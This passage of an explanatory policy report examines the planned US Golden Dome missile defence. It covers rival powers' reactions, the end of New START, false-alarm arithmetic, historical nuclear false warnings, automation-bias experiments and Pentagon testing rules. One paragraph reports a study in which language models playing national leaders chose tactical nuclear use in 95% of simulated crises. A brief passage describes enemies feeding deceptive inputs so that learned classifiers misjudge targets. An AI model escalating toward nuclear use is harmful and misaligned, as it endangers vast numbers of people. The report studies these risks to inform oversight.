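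China and Russia have an interest in stopping an American weapon, and their own record weakens their complaints about weapons in space. Air University (2025), which is part of the US Air Force, notes that Xi and Putin left their own countries' space-based programmes out of those complaints. China has tested an orbital bombardment system, and Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. But this hypocrisy does not make the fear of a first strike false, and the arithmetic behind that fear is the same whoever raises it.

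Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie surveyed Russian and Chinese commentary for *Golden Dome for America*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They found considerable doubt as well as alarm. Chinese analysts point to weak American industry, cost overruns and the slow progress of the next homeland interceptor. Some Russian experts question whether later presidents will pay for Golden Dome. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in May 2025 that the system "must be taken very seriously" but that Russian missiles could get through any defence.

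Unlike the cautious planner in the example, Russian and Chinese experts do not take American claims at face value, but they have little to replace them with. Chinese writers have tried to work out Golden Dome's layers for themselves, and Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian analyst, has had to rely on leaks. He thinks the system may be meant to defeat attacks by North Korea or Iran and only reduce the damage from a Russian or Chinese one, far less than Trump promised.

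Wang and MacKenzie argue that Golden Dome's political message may matter to China at least as much as its technical results. On their reading, Chinese analysts see the system as proof of American hostility because it is explicitly aimed at great powers. If so, a disappointing test would not reassure them much, though it could still lead Chinese planners to want fewer extra warheads.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

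Soviet leaders once supported missile defence. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin suggested that a country relying on defensive weapons did more for peace than one relying on offensive weapons, as Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton recall in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed only small local defences. Russia still has one around Moscow.

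Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up protecting most of their cities, and in return neither had to keep building more missiles to get through the other's defences. The two countries also agreed their first limits on offensive weapons that year, because such limits are much easier to accept when the number of missiles needed for retaliation is unlikely to rise sharply.

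After leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the United States built only Ground-based Midcourse Defense, whose 44 unreliable interceptors were far too few to stop a Russian attack. Even so, according to Lamb and Grego, Putin called the several new nuclear delivery systems he announced in 2018 a response to the American withdrawal.

The Russian weapons include:

- the Avangard glide vehicle;
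- the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile;
- the Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, which no missile defence could stop because it travels under water.

Russia's reaction to the 44 American interceptors is the best real evidence that a weak defence can provoke a strong response. Russian planners were probably less worried by those interceptors than by what the United States might build next, once the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty no longer limited it. According to Wang and MacKenzie, Putin had privately promised countermeasures as early as 2000, before the United States withdrew from the treaty.

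But Putin also had reasons to blame Washington for weapons he wanted anyway. Russia had old Soviet missiles to replace and an arms industry to support, and unusual weapons bring prestige. No public evidence shows which of these programmes Russia would have cancelled if the treaty had survived.

### What is Golden Dome responsible for so far?

China's build-up is harder to explain by American defences, and most of it cannot be a response to Golden Dome. The Chinese arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Trump signed the Golden Dome order only in January 2025. Earlier American defences may have contributed, as may American conventional missiles, rivalry over Taiwan and a desire for great-power status.

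Wang and MacKenzie expect China to see Golden Dome as proof that the build-up it had already chosen was right. They think China and Russia will both put more into existing programmes and are unlikely to start completely new ones. China would add warheads, hypersonic weapons and perhaps orbital bombardment systems, while Russia would spend more on the Burevestnik and the Poseidon.

If they are right, Golden Dome's influence will be hard to measure, because analysts would have to estimate how many weapons China would have built without it. The projection of about 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 is a rough baseline. A much higher total would suggest that something new had led China to build more, but Golden Dome would be only one possible cause.

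Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, treat two Russian weapons displays in autumn 2025 as an early sign of how rivals may respond to an ambitious missile defence. The displays show how Putin wants other governments to see his arsenal. They are weaker evidence of what Russia will build, since a government can respond to a new threat by displaying weapons from an existing programme.

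Rivals have a strong reason to respond by adding missiles, because countering them is expensive. On CBO's figures, if China added ten missiles and could fire them all at once, the United States would need roughly another 7,800 orbiting interceptors to keep up. Senator Angus King, who opposes a large shield, told officials in 2025 that the "economics don't work".

Rivals can also attack the defence itself. Scientific American reports Laura Grego's warning that space-based interceptors could destroy other countries' satellites, and that an adversary might use a nuclear explosion in space to clear many interceptors at once. These threats would give both sides another reason to strike early in a crisis. A rival expecting war would want to destroy the interceptors before they could be used, and their owner would want to act before losing them.

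### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

New START lapsed for reasons other than Golden Dome. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine, although he promised to respect the treaty's limits. He later offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power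 was no longer appropriate. His argument was reasonable, because China's arsenal is growing and no treaty limits it.

The lapse makes a Russian response to Golden Dome easier. Russia can put more warheads on missiles it already has, which is much quicker than building new missiles, and no inspectors will count them. The United States can do the same. So each country now has to guess at the other's offensive forces, and Russia also has to guess at America's defence.

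Talks have made no progress. The day after New START ended, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start negotiations quickly. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington had refused a dialogue under current conditions. China has endorsed freezing strategic weapons at the New START limits, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. But the treaty never limited China's weapons, and in May 2026 Russia backed China's refusal to join any US-Russian talks.

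Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

Missile defence is one of several obstacles to a new treaty, and the lack of a treaty also encourages missile defence. MIT physicist David Wright told Scientific American that when politicians have no arms control to offer, the easiest answer to a missile threat is to promise money for defence.

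### Leaders who trust an unproven shield

The same inflated claim can mislead the country that built the defence. In the example, a leader who believes the 80% figure expects 6 of the 30 retaliating warheads to get through. If the true rate is 40%, 18 will. If the software has a flaw that affects every shot, all 30 could.

Most leaders would see even six nuclear explosions on their cities as a catastrophe, so misplaced confidence in a missile defence is unlikely to persuade anyone to start a nuclear war outright. It could more easily affect smaller decisions. A president who trusted the defence might issue an ultimatum or bomb another country's missile bases, believing the enemy could do little in return.

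Space4Peace's *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* applies this argument to the Middle East. As the Trump administration was sending Patriot and THAAD batteries there, the article warned of a "dangerous illusion" that America's allies had become missile-proof. It argued that Iran would have every reason to try to overwhelm their defences. The war with Iran followed in 2026, but showing that missile defences had made leaders bolder would require evidence of what they believed when they decided to fight.

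According to Liang, Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would intercept missiles "even if they are launched from other sides of the world". The first stage is much narrower in scope, but a president could declare it operational in 2028, and a later president might remember the declaration better than the system's limits. Military advisers could correct the mistake in private, but they would need accurate performance figures, and the Pentagon office that would produce them independently has lost much of its staff.

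### The case that defence strengthens deterrence

Supporters' strongest argument concerns small attacks. Suppose an enemy wants to fire a single warhead at an American base to frighten Washington into backing down in a regional war. Without a defence, one reliable missile is enough. If the defence stops 80% of warheads and each interception is independent, the enemy has to fire 14 warheads to have at least a 95% chance that one or more arrive. Even if the defence stops only 40%, the enemy has to fire 4.

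A leader might hope that the United States would not answer one warhead with a full nuclear strike, but that would be much harder to hope for after firing 14. The defence therefore removes the less risky option of a small strike. Uncertainty also discourages a limited strike, because an attacker who doesn't know whether the true interception rate is 40% or 80% has to plan for 80%. The same uncertainty made the planner in the earlier example build too many warheads.

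Defending a few important places can also make a crisis calmer, because leaders who are confident they could still give orders after an attack have less reason to fire in a hurry. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, has published a proposal to protect selected critical zones instead of the whole country. It would make nuclear command and control more likely to survive an attack and give a president more time to decide, and it would cost much less than the original Golden Dome plan.

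A defence like this protects the ability to retaliate, so it can make a first strike less attractive without threatening the other side's second strike. The first stage of Golden Dome, which emphasises stopping a decapitation attack, partly fits this description. But rivals have read Trump's order and know about the 2035 stage. They may see the defence of a few sites as the start of a national one, particularly if the two use the same satellites and software.

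Swope and Dalton argue more broadly that strategic stability assumes all sides want a balance, and they see no sign of this in China or Russia. China has tripled its arsenal since 2020, and Russia has built a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet Union put the first weapon in space, and China and Russia have both objected to American missile defences whatever form they took. On this view, if rivals will arm and complain anyway, the United States gives up protection and gains nothing by holding back. Swope and Dalton accept that China and Russia may develop weapons to beat the shield, but they compare this to what happened with tanks and stealth aircraft, and argue that the prospect of countermeasures was no reason for the United States to give up stealth.

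Most of China's existing build-up came before Golden Dome, which supports their argument. But a country that would expand anyway can still expand faster or further in response to a new defence. The comparison with stealth is also incomplete, because a stealth aircraft can remain useful after an enemy improves its radar, while a shield against nuclear weapons may leave the country worse off if the enemy responds with several hundred more warheads. Whether it does depends on how cheaply the enemy can respond, and for space-based interceptors the figures show a cost advantage for the attacker.

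Supporters also hope that the shield will persuade rivals to negotiate. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, called it an "incredible bargaining chip" before anyone had built it. Swope and Dalton think it could prompt new talks on arms control and crisis management. So far it hasn't led to a negotiation, and the Shenzhen declaration does not amount to one. The shield is also useful as a bargaining chip only if the United States is willing to trade it, and Trump has promised the public that it will be finished.

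Swope and Dalton want more openness with Congress about costs and plans, a clear account of what missile defence and nuclear deterrence will each do, and proof that space-based interceptors are worth the money. They do not argue for building everything at once. CSIS receives some funding from Lockheed Martin and other possible contractors, Scientific American notes. But these recommendations would slow the part of Golden Dome that could bring contractors the most work.

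### How much is due to haste, and how much to AI?

A large national defence would trouble Russia and China even if the Pentagon tested it perfectly and used no AI. In the example, the state would want 300 warheads if there were no defence, 500 if tests showed a 40% success rate, and, with sound reason, 1,100 if the defence had a proven 80% success rate. Good testing can therefore prevent the part of a build-up that comes from exaggeration, but excellent results might alarm rivals more than no results.

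Haste adds to the problem when the Pentagon announces a capability before measuring it, because rivals then have to prepare for the claimed capability and American leaders may come to believe the claim. Haste matters less if the Pentagon says plainly what it is fielding, as Guetlein did in part in September 2026. A slower programme with the same final aim would still cause much of the same alarm, because Russian and Chinese planners are also thinking about the 2030s.

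There is little sign so far that AI has influenced rival powers' reaction. In their May 2025 statement, Xi and Putin object to Golden Dome's reach, its weapons in space and its connection with a first strike. They mention military AI separately, and only to call for more cooperation on it.

AI could make the defence harder to judge from outside. A foreign government can estimate how many shots a defence has by photographing interceptor silos and tracking satellites, but it cannot see the AI model that tells warheads from decoys this way. The owner could also replace that model with a better one through a software update, without any visible construction. A cautious rival may therefore assume that its decoys will fail and build more warheads instead.

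The United States could in principle reassure a rival by showing how the model performs, but the test data would also reveal which decoys work against it. Space-based interceptors would need a great deal of automation, as Lamb points out in *The "Golden Dome"*, so a rival would have to consider both how many warheads they could stop and what their software might do during a crisis.

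## Could an automated defence cause or worsen a crisis by mistake?

A missile defence has to watch the sky constantly, and almost all of that time nobody is attacking. Its software therefore has far more chances to mistake something harmless for a missile than to recognise a real one.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the software classifies 10,000 events a day, such as bright spots in an infrared image or new radar tracks, and raises a false alarm over one harmless event in a million. It will raise an average of 3.65 false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once in a hundred years, only about one alarm in 366 is real. In a two-week crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%, even if the crisis does nothing to raise the software's error rate.

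The number of mistaken shots depends on who checks the alarms and how long they have. A crew with several minutes and separate sensor data might catch 99% of false alarms, which leaves one mistaken shot about every 27 years. If haste cuts the catch rate to 90%, the crew would fire by mistake once every 2.7 years. A fully automatic system would do so more than three times a year. To limit mistaken shots to one a century, it could raise false alarms for no more than about three in every billion harmless events.

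These numbers are invented, but American warning crews have dealt with a similar stream of doubtful events. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) presents an investigation of the system for the Senate. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147, nearly two a week, about possible threats to North America. Four times they went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but they never reached the last stage, a conference with the president.

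### What people caught, and how long they had

| Date | Cause of the warning | What exposed the mistake | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American displays | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | First doubts within 1 minute, judged false in under 6 |
| March 1980 | The possible path of a Soviet training missile covered Alaska and part of Oregon | Further tracking showed it landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union | 5 minutes from the start of the conference |
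| June 1980 | A faulty chip put 2s in place of 0s in messages about missile numbers | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers | Minutes |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite took sunlight on clouds for missile launches | The duty officer thought a real first strike would be much larger than five missiles | About 5 minutes |
| January 1995 | Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile | Its path led away from Russia | Minutes |

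The November 1979 timings come from a memo by Defense Secretary Harold Brown, which Odom passed to the White House's national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The March 1980 case is from Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), and the 1983 case is from Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

In most of these cases people compared the alarm with a second source of information. In November 1979 the display at NORAD showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but command posts that received data directly from the sensors could see that they had detected none. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, relied on his training and his expectation that a war would begin with a large attack. Engineers could have written a rule to ignore alarms that showed only a few missiles, but the system would then also have ignored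 a real small attack.

Some forces reacted to false alarms before people stopped them. In November 1979, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines. In October 1979, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile off Oregon. William Odom, the White House military aide who took the call, wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

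Poor testing arrangements helped to cause the November alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing software on NORAD's computer when a simulated attack somehow moved to the live display. Newspapers wrongly blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape, and many accounts still do. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. GAO found that the Air Force had accepted NORAD's computer system two months before the alarm despite its deficiencies. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers. The military made repairs, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false events had not stopped.

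The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms have historically been more common early in a warning system's life. The Soviet satellite network was fairly new when it sent a false alarm to Petrov's command post. Golden Dome may therefore produce the most false alarms in its first years, when its crews will have the least experience with it.

Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had recognised the bad data and prevented any irrevocable step. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the same alarms could have ended worse during a serious dispute with Moscow or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly attributes the absence of nuclear war during the Cold War more to successful de-escalation than to low risk. The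 record shows that people can catch false warnings when they have about five minutes and an independent source of data, but it is weak evidence about how crews with neither would perform.

### From a software error to a crisis

The most direct danger is that the defence shoots at a space launch or a missile test. This would happen if the software classified the rocket as an attacking missile and either the crew agreed or the system was in automatic mode. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile tests, but launch announcements help only if they reach the people or software making the decision. Norway announced its 1995 launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

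A false-alarm rate per million events can hide the danger of mistaking a space launch for a missile, because most of those events look nothing like an attack. Suppose the defence sees 200 foreign rocket launches a year and misjudges one in a thousand. It would make a serious mistake every five years on average, even if it never confused a forest fire with a missile. China launches dozens of space rockets a year, some carrying astronauts, and shooting one down would be a peacetime attack on a nuclear power. Such a mistake is unlikely when a person approves each shot and the rocket's course is already clear, but an automatic boost-phase system would lack both protections.

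Another country could also mistake an interceptor for an attack. Interceptors launched from Alaska are large rockets, and if the United States fired several at a North Korean missile, Russian radars might see them rising roughly towards Russia. For this to lead to disaster, Russian officers would have to miss the North Korean launch, misjudge the interceptors' path and persuade their leaders that a handful of rockets was the start of a war. Messages between Washington and Moscow could help, and a 1976 US-Soviet protocol updated the arrangements for sending them. A nuclear response is therefore improbable in quiet times. Interceptors in orbit would be harder to interpret, because they could be fired from above Russia or China, leaving little time for a message. The Space Review warns that putting them there may cause more escalation than deterrence, though this is a judgement and not a measured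 risk.

Debris from a mistaken hit on a climbing rocket is a slower danger. Most of the fragments would fall back to Earth, but some could strike satellites first. China's crewed space station orbits at roughly 400 kilometres, within the range of altitudes planned for the interceptors. Most early-warning satellites fly far higher, so debris from a low intercept probably would not reach them. But if a country lost any important satellite during a crisis, its officers might have to decide whether the loss was an accident or the start of an attack, with little physical evidence to examine.

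An error could also spread from the defence to the people who control nuclear weapons. Deaile explains that homeland missile defence begins with the national system for detecting and assessing an attack, which nuclear commanders also use. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report that the Pentagon's strategy for joining up its command networks includes nuclear command and control. If a model wrongly labelled an object a warhead and that label reached a nuclear command post through two networks, officers could mistake the single error for two independent confirmations.

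The 1980 crews avoided this because they could compare displays fed directly by the sensors with displays fed by NORAD's computer. Before that June, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, he normally had to compare the two kinds of display first. Golden Dome's single picture of a missile's whole flight would be easier to use, but if it replaced the separate displays, officers could no longer make the comparison that exposed the faulty chip.

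The software can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real missile. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the defence will then miss more real launches. Hart and Goldwater described this trade-off as a continuing problem for the warning satellites. A missed missile does more harm if leaders trusted the defence, because they may have left bombers on the ground or refused a compromise they would otherwise have accepted. After the missile landed, they would have to choose a response while doubting the system's other readings.

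### Do people catch the computer's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether it was right or wrong.

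After receiving AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more likely to defer to it, but switching is only a rough measure of bias because some of the advice was correct.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier experiment, using the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

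| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row, which adjusts for differences between the groups, is the most relevant to a missile crew facing a false alarm. If crews accepted 8.3% of the 3.65 false alarms a year in the earlier example, they would fire by mistake about once every three years. A real crew would be better trained and have colleagues and more equipment, but would also be more afraid, so this calculation shows only that a small bias can matter.

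The results are encouraging for military training, but they do not prove that training made the difference, because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the public, and took the test three years later. Both groups also rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system.

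The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that it was still being tested. This is sensible if the description is true. But if officials exaggerate what Golden Dome's tests have shown, the best-trained operators may trust the system too much because they pay attention to testing.

The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. These may be more common in a system that runs quietly for years. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make its rare mistakes harder to catch. Smaller crews would add to the problem. Defense One reported a description of AI-assisted fire control that would cut the crew from a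 dozen people to two, which would save money but leave fewer people to notice a strange reading.

### Automation on the nuclear side

A false alarm is more dangerous if the other country has automated part of its response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, partly because its leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could retaliate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that, once switched on, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found an explosion and no link, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. A missile warning alone was therefore not enough, and a person still had to order the launch. A rival that fears a first strike backed by Golden Dome has a similar reason to automate, and might choose a design with fewer checks.

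Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. In their experiments, British members of parliament and two samples of the public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against countries that helped it. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence, though inconsistent, that people considered automated threats more credible or were readier to give in to them. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of parliament did not. Leaders may therefore see an advantage in giving up control, even though that advantage comes from the danger of doing so.

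Experiments with language models are less relevant to missile defence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. These results are a reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but a model that sorts radar tracks does not choose a strategy.

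### When someone wants the mistake

The arithmetic so far covers only accidental errors. An enemy could try to cause errors by feeding false data to the sensors, breaking into the network or presenting objects that the learned software misclassifies. It might want the defence to waste interceptors or fail to fire at a real missile. A third party could try to start a fight between two others, though it would need access to well-guarded systems and would risk discovery.

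Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether crews who had handled erroneous data so well could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. An attacker could use false alarms to get crews used to dismissing warnings. Checking one sensor against another is also less reliable when an enemy can try to deceive both. Fujimoto and Benz add that arms inspectors can measure physical weapons but have no comparable way to establish beforehand that an AI system will not behave harmfully. After a strange event, the two sides might be unable to prove to each other that it was an accident.

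### How a defence could calm a crisis

The case for automating a defence is much stronger than the case for automating a nuclear force. An interceptor carries no nuclear warhead and is designed to destroy a missile rather than a city. If a crew in Alaska fires at a target that does not exist, the usual result is the loss of an expensive rocket over the ocean and some urgent telephone calls. A nuclear missile launched in response to the same false alarm could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

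Better sensors may also prevent false warnings. In March 1980, officers needed five minutes to learn that the Soviet missile would land in Kamchatka. Satellites that follow missiles throughout their flight could narrow down its path sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz cite researchers who expect AI to provide earlier and more accurate warning, which would give leaders more time to think. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that such tools could offset or even reverse the harm AI does to crisis management, if governments deploy them in time.

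A defence might give a president the most extra time when only one or two missiles appear to be coming. During the false alarm of November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a later account by the former defence secretary Robert Gates. A president who expects the defence to stop a small attack, and knows that commanders will survive if it fails, can wait to see whether anything lands, and nothing will if the warning was false. This strengthens the case for protecting command centres. But this reasoning does not apply to an apparent attack by hundreds of missiles, like the one the displays showed in 1979, because no president would expect the defence to stop it.

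### Why boost-phase defence is the hardest case

A crew has minutes to check an alarm in midcourse defence but only seconds in boost-phase defence. Lamb estimates that the system would usually need at least 30 seconds after an interceptor could first be fired to determine whether the rocket was an ICBM on an attacking path. Firing at the first opportunity would therefore often mean launching before the crew or the system had identified the target.

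The usual cross-check would also come too late for a system that intercepts fast-burning missiles in their boost phase. American warning relies on both satellites, which detect a missile's heat, and ground radars, which detect the object itself, because the two rarely make the same mistake. But the radars pick up an ICBM several minutes after the satellites do, and by then a fast-burning missile has finished its boost phase. During the false alarm of November 1979, officers took up to a minute to begin doubting the warning and nearly six minutes to reach a final judgement, so a boost-phase system could have fired while they were still comparing their screens.

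A mistake would also happen in the worst place, over or near the territory of the country that launched the rocket. Officials could put far fewer harmless rockets at risk by turning on automatic fire only when an attack seemed likely, or by limiting it to launches from North Korea. Neither limit would help much in a crisis with North Korea itself, when automatic fire would be on and North Korea might test a missile as a warning.

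### Which mistakes testing could find

Ordinary false alarms are among the easiest faults to test for, because the test needs no target missile. Engineers can connect the software to live sensors, disconnect it from the weapons, and record each time it would have fired. At 10,000 events a day, about 300 days without a false alarm would support, with 95% confidence, a claim of fewer than one per million events. A trial that covered every season would also expose the software to changes in the angle of sunlight, like the one that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm. But supporting a claim of fewer than one false alarm a century would take about 300 years without one, so no trial alone could justify leaving people out of the decision to fire.

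Testers can also replay the old cases, cut off a sensor, corrupt a message as the faulty chip did, and check that a simulated attack cannot reach a live display. They can give crews wrong advice without warning, or give none during a simulated attack to look for the errors of omission that the West Point experiment missed. They cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, an enemy's best deception, or how Russian officers would react to an unexpected interceptor.

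## What oversight exists, and what has been proposed?

Even feasible tests of a missile defence will happen only if they are required. American law requires operational tests of major weapons, and Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review many autonomous ones. Both fit a new tank or missile better than a network of existing weapons whose software changes every few weeks.

### The duty to test before full production

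Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reminded Hegseth in August 2026.

Under the main testing law, a major programme may not go beyond "low-rate initial production", a first small batch, until the military has completed operational testing. DOT&E must approve the test plan beforehand and afterwards report to Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon worked. The manufacturer's staff may take part in the test only in roles they would also have in war.

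This law requires the Pentagon to complete the test and report the result, but the weapon does not have to pass. It restricts production but not use, so a service can field the first batch while testing continues. If that batch exceeds a tenth of the planned total, the Pentagon has to give Congress its reasons. The law still holds back most of the order for a missile that the Army wants to buy by the thousand, but a small first stage of Golden Dome might need only the first batch. Ground-based Midcourse Defense went into service in 2004 while it was formally still in development.

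Software has no production rate. Once the command software runs at one site, engineers can copy it to every other site the same day. An oversight duty suited to software would apply to its first operational use and to each large change after that.

### Do the testers have enough money?

Section 904 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for DOT&E's director to carry out the office's legal duties. The Secretary must also provide for contracts with outside research centres, like the contract Hegseth ended in 2025.

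The Pentagon's next budget request would nevertheless cut the office's budget by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Warren and her colleagues argued in August that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting the requirement. They are probably right in substance, but Section 904 would be hard to enforce because it sets no figure, so the Secretary who cut the office also judges what is enough. DOT&E's study of its own workload could supply a figure, and Warren asked in her letter for a copy when the office completes it.

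Congress also asked DOT&E, in the explanatory statement accompanying a spending act, to report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. Agencies usually follow such statements, but they do not bind the Pentagon as the act itself does. The report had not arrived by May 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

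### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is the main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it covers Patriot's automatic mode even though that mode follows written rules.

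Every such weapon must undergo realistic testing and let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the reviews, but no major new limits. It quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the changes and later ran the automation bias experiments with Kahn, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Garamone (2023), in the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the core as unchanged. Klare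 (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version was meant to make deployment easier. Both can be right, because a clearer procedure helps a programme get through the reviews even if the core is unchanged.

The directive exempts a weapon from the senior reviews if an operator supervises it, its targets are objects rather than people, and it defends a staffed installation or a crewed ship against a sudden or very large attack. Missile defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis fit this description fairly well. The exemption is reasonable, since crews have little time to react and decades of experience with these systems. But limiting targets to objects depends on identifying them correctly. A Patriot system once misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing the jet's crew. The exemption covers only the senior reviews, so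 the testing requirement still applies.

Patriot batteries around Washington could fit within the exemption. A constellation of orbiting interceptors protecting a continent would be hard to describe as the local defence of an installation, so an automatic mode for it would probably need both reviews. The command software is harder to classify, because it may assign a target to an interceptor hundreds of miles away without being a weapon in the ordinary sense.

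CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating any software that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon. It argues that officials still apply the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to the drone or missile, although the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs it. CSIS favours faster adoption of autonomy, so its proposal is not an attempt to stop such systems. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for the definitions to be updated.

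For Golden Dome, this change would require review of the software that matches interceptors to targets, even if no interceptor qualified for review on its own. The reviews could cause long delays if officials had to approve every update. Officials could avoid most of these delays by approving a type of software with stated limits, such as which missiles it may engage and which modes it may use, and reviewing it again only when engineers want to exceed those limits.

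On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December.

In April the US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The doctrine now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is not literally true of Patriot's automatic mode, unless the critical decision is the one to switch the mode on. The doctrine concerns targeting in general and may change little for air defence crews. It refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

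### Faster approvals, and a rule for AI-written code

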